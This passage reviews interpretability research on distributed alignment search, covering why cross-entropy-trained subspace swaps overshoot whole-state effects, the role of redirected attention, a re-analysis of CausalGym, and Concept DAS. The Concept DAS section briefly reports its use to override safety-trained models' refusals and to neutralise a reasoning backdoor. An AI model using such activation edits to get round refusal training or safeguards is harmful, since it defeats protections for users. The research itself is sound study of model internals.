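DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability of the desired answer. This loss keeps falling as p rises past its value in the donor's output. In the earlier three-token example, the base gives probabilities of (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and the donor gives (0.15, 0.70, 0.15). Replacing the entire input therefore raises the log odds of B against A by 3.08, an increase that Tanyel and Ayvaz call the total effect, T. The table compares a swap that reproduces the donor's output with one that overshoots it.

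| Output after the swap | Effect | Cross-entropy | Squared error from T | Jensen–Shannon divergence from donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) | T | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) | 2.2 T | 0.01 | 14.0 | 0.10 |

Cross-entropy rewards the overshoot, while the other two objectives penalise it. To first order, an objective that only rewards a larger average effect selects the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. Cross-entropy behaves much like such an objective until p is close to 1.

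### Fourteen models at the readout

A whole-state swap at the readout reproduces the donor's output, so its effect is exactly T. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one direction at the readout for each of 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from six published sources and covered grammar, sentiment, facts about entities and indirect object identification. For each task and model, they used the same three random starting directions with each objective and measured the effects on separate test pairs.

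The analysis covered 1,168 combinations of task and model that had enough test pairs and a clearly positive T. In 1,124 of these, a direct search found a direction whose effect exceeded T. DAS trained with cross-entropy also exceeded T in 1,096 of those 1,124, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across the models. When DAS was instead trained with squared error to match each pair's total effect, its effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. Only the loss had changed, so the network alone cannot explain why cross-entropy gave the larger effect.

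The geometry also predicts how large the excess can be. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between w and the average change in the state was 79.7°, for which the formula gives 3.3 T. The angle measured on training pairs predicted the largest effect on test pairs with a median error of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which limits its final logits with a curved function. In Gemma-2, the largest effect exceeded the first-order prediction in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after the researchers removed the limit.

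Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for interference by changing the pairs in six tasks on grammatical number. The original pairs could differ in both noun and number, such as "senators" and "minister", while the new pairs differed only in number. If changing the noun had worked against the donor's answer, the new pairs should have shown less excess, but they did not. The median effect of DAS was 1.20–2.14 T with the new pairs and 1.17–2.09 T with the old ones, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out one source of interference, but the new pairs still do not separate number from other features of the plural form.

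The excess persists on new inputs that are similar to the training ones. On new sentence templates for indirect object identification with two names, DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases. Larger changes to the inputs often removed the excess. When a direction trained on one kind of sentiment template was tested on another, its median effect was 0.83 T.

Training with cross-entropy can also miss directions that exceed T. This happened in 28 cases, and in 27 of them the base answer was "ever", to which the models typically gave a probability below 1%. Lowering the base answer's logit reduces cross-entropy in proportion to that answer's probability, so lowering "ever" further would have reduced the loss very little. The same change would have counted in full toward the log odds.

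In tasks with twenty names, no single direction exceeded T in any model, as in the example of two pairs with different directions. With 16 or more dimensions, DAS exceeded T in every case.

### Sites inside the network

A site inside the network usually carries only part of the total effect, because the output also depends on other positions. The effect of a subspace swap should therefore be compared with the measured effect of swapping the whole state at that site, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call G. They compared DAS with G in six models of up to one billion parameters, at every second layer and at each region of the sentence, such as the subject or the verb.

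The effect of DAS was significantly larger than G at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach, with a median excess of 0.14 T at those 16,489 sites. Patching one position can miss information that the model stores across two, so the researchers also measured what each site added when they patched it together with one other region of the same layer. The effect of DAS was still significantly larger than G*, the better of the two references, at 15,998 sites.

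Aiming at T no longer solves the problem here, because most sites produce less than T when the model runs normally. When DAS was trained with a squared error aimed at T, its median effect was 0.09 T above G, close to the 0.11 T for cross-entropy. With the same loss aimed at G, the effect stayed near G. This confirms that the target controls the size of the effect. It doesn't show that the resulting direction carries the variable, since DAS was trained to produce an effect of that size.

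Swapping along an untrained direction can also move the output more than swapping the whole state. On tasks other than indirect object identification, swapping along the difference between class averages gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect, summed over all sites, and swapping along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between these two gave 2.11 times the whole-state effect, as the geometry suggests. The excess therefore depends on the choice of direction, and training is only one way to choose it.

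The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network than at the readout. The excess it predicted had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured excess. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, and most of the effect at those sites passed through attention.

### How a swap draws attention to its own position

A swap at an earlier position can change how strongly later positions attend to it. For an attention head at the last position, let a be the gradient of its score for the swapped position with respect to the state at that position. Swapping the whole state changes the score by about a·Δ. Swapping along d changes it by about (a·d)(d·Δ), which can be as large as ½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|). This is the same formula as for the output, with a in place of w.

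Suppose the head gives the position 1% of its attention and a·Δ = 0, meaning the head does not respond to the difference between the two inputs. To first order, swapping the whole state leaves the weight at 1%. But if |a||Δ| = 10, swapping only the best single direction raises the score by 5. This multiplies the odds of attending to the position by e⁵ ≈ 148, so the weight rises to 60%.

A film review shows this in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The base sentence is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the donor replaces "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated". At the verb in layer 10, swapping the whole state had an effect of 0.09 T, while swapping only the DAS subspace had an effect of 0.86 T. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the DAS effect fell to 0.09 T.

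These averages include swaps from negative reviews into positive ones and the reverse. In the training run the researchers examined closely, swapping from a negative review into a positive one raised a later head's attention to the verb. The opposite swap lowered that attention and changed the answer by only 0.03 T. If the direction simply carried sentiment, one would expect it to work both ways.

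Heads can still pass on altered values when their attention weights are frozen. Summed over all 18,221 sites, freezing removed 58% of the excess of DAS over G, but only 10% of the whole-state swap's effect. The excess therefore depends much more on redirected attention than the whole-state effect does. In tasks on negation and displaced question words, freezing removed a median of 57–72% of the total DAS effect, depending on the model, compared with only 16–26% in tasks on agreement.

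The formula does not reliably predict where this will happen. It describes the first block that reads the altered state, but the largest rise in attention often came in a later block. Simple measures, such as the size of the change in the state, predicted the role of attention at least as well as the formula did.

### Re-reading the CausalGym ranking

CausalGym uses pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which the model should continue with "is" and "are". Arora and colleagues used 400 training pairs to find one direction per method at each layer and region, then measured how far swapping it shifted the log odds on 100 test pairs. A method's score is its effect at the best region in each layer, averaged over layers.

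They suspected that DAS might do well partly because it trains on the model's outputs. As a control, they repeated the experiment with the two answers replaced by the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the original score minus the control score. The table shows their averages for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, followed by Tanyel and Ayvaz's median ratio to the whole-state score.

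| Method | Score | Selectivity | Score / whole-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 2.38 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Difference of class means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| k-means clustering | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.48 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 1.78 | 0.46 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

DAS scores nearly three times as high as the linear probe but has lower selectivity. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of its advantage came from access to the outputs. They also found that DAS produced effects in a newly initialised model.

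Across all nine published model sizes, DAS exceeded the whole-state score in 251 of 261 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740. Some of the lower scores came from a programming error. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code exchanged the token positions of the base and donor inputs, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting the positions in the five smallest models raised the difference of means on those tasks from a median of 0.58–0.78 times the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98 times. Retrained DAS still reached 1.9–3.7 times the whole-state score.

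DAS might also score higher because it finds better regions. To check this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the experiments in six models and measured G* at the regions where DAS did best. The whole-state swap had about the same effect there as at its own best regions. DAS therefore scored higher because it had a larger effect at a given region, not because it chose better regions.

Some of CausalGym's conclusions still hold under this comparison. In one task, "No" at the start of a sentence makes "any" a likely continuation, whereas "The" makes "some" more likely. Arora and colleagues inferred that the model passes this information from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state swaps in the one-billion-parameter model showed the same route, with the largest effect at "No" up to layer 3 and at the main verb from layer 9. But DAS swaps had an effect of 1.1–1.4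 T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state swaps had an effect of at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect.

The sentiment direction's 109.8% is weaker evidence that part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment in the same model and obtained 114.7%, with a 95% interval of 85–137%. Because the interval includes 100%, which is the effect of the whole-state swap, the direction's effect is not reliably larger.

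### Comparing each effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a trained direction:

1. Measure G*, the effect of the whole-state swap at the same site, either alone or as an addition to one other region of the layer.
2. Report the trained effect divided by G*. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the chosen direction and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
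3. If G* is not reliably above zero, do not take the trained effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also advise freezing attention to see how much of the effect depends on it. The steps need at most five altered runs per test pair. The table shows these steps applied to the film review and to a second sentence about a doctor.

| Site | DAS effect | G* | Ratio | Removed by freezing attention |
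|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 T | 0.50 T | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 T | 0.10 T | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 T | T | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 T | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 (doctor sentence) | 0.49 T | about 0 | – | 12% |

A ratio below 1 is acceptable because G* may include information that the model holds jointly at two positions. The last two sites are off-route, Tanyel and Ayvaz's term for sites where DAS changes the output but swapping the whole state has no clear positive effect. They found 4,300 such sites. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T.

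An excess may not show up in interchange accuracy. In 317 of the 1,103 readout cases where the effect of DAS exceeded T, both DAS and the whole-state swap were 100% accurate. In 555 cases, DAS was significantly more accurate. A whole-state swap at the readout is as accurate as the model is on the donor inputs, so in these 555 cases the trained swap produced correct answers that the model does not normally give.

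G* can miss information that the model spreads widely, because it uses only the last token of each region and at most one additional region. The measurements inside the network used single directions, mostly in small models, and none of the models was instruction-tuned. A more fundamental limit is that the check covers only the size of an effect, so a direction can match G* exactly and still be the wrong direction for the variable.

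The comparison also works best when the hypothesis predicts the donor's own answer, as it did in all 90 tasks. In the addition example, swapping only the carry should give 32, while swapping the whole state at a site that held everything would give 77. The whole-state swap would score poorly on the desired answer, but that wouldn't count against a subspace that scored well. The same applies to RAVEL, where the goal is to change one attribute of a city and keep the others.

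### Concept DAS

Another response to the problem is to change the loss. In *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced Concept DAS (CDAS), which keeps the swap from DAS but trains the direction to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the altered output and the donor's output. They developed it for steering, where they argue that methods that maximise the probability of desired text tend to overfit and sometimes produce unnatural outputs.

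A swap suits steering because its strength needs little tuning and exchanging the base and donor reverses its direction. On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, CDAS did not always outperform methods that train on preferences between outputs, but it seemed to benefit more from larger models. Bao and colleagues also used CDAS to override the refusals of safety-trained models and to neutralise a backdoor in a model's written reasoning. In both cases, it steered the model systematically while preserving the model's general usefulness.

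Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the same objective and found that its median effect at the readout was 0.91–1.06 T, depending on the model, which is far closer to T than cross-entropy's median effect. Individual cases still ranged from −0.15 T to 1.95 T, because the divergence compares the whole vocabulary and not just the two answers.

Inside the network, CDAS has the same problem as a squared error aimed at T. Its target is the donor's complete output, even at a site that normally contributes little to it. Matching that output limits overshoot but does not confine the swap to routes the model ordinarily uses. Among 4,630 sites where G* was not clearly positive, CDAS was off-route at 3,720 and cross-entropy DAS at 4,300.

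### What a defender of large effects can answer

The simplest defence of a larger effect is that the researcher may want it. Someone who steers a model cares whether the output changes as intended and whether the model keeps its other abilities. Tanyel and Ayvaz agree that the altered output does move further, so the excess is not an artefact of the metric. Grant and colleagues hold that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim being made, and Liu and Chen accept that unusual activity may be acceptable if the claim is only that a subspace can control behaviour.

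One can also treat the excess as a discovery about the network. Wu and colleagues wrote that well-supported examples of such effects would be "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". The range of possible effects is a property of the network, since Tanyel and Ayvaz can estimate it before training any direction. It also grew with model size in the three families where they tested this. The strongest effect at the readout, as a multiple of T, was typically 24–41% higher in the largest of each family's three models than in the smallest. This argument supports a claim about what the network can do when someone alters its state, which is weaker than a claim about how it normally computes its answer.

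A defender could add that trained swaps often succeed without unusual internal activity. In an unmodified Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, Liu and Chen barred DAS from using its original direction or the leading principal component. It still succeeded in 24–33% of cases, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. They think the genuine signal extends beyond the directions they excluded. Their result is compatible with that of Tanyel and Ayvaz, who found much of the excess in routes through attention, because Liu and Chen examined feed-forward neurons at the last position and did not test those routes.

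The figures for swaps may not apply to other interventions. Many steering methods add the difference between two class averages, and swapping along such a direction had about the same effect as swapping the whole state. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that freezing all attention scores reduced the performance of refusal steering by only 8.83%, so steering may depend less on redirected attention than trained swaps do.

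The distinction between control and explanation still matters for edits meant to make a model safer. An edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it through a route the model does not normally use, leaving the original route in place. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise this possibility but do not test it. Testing it would require a reference for edits that have no donor.
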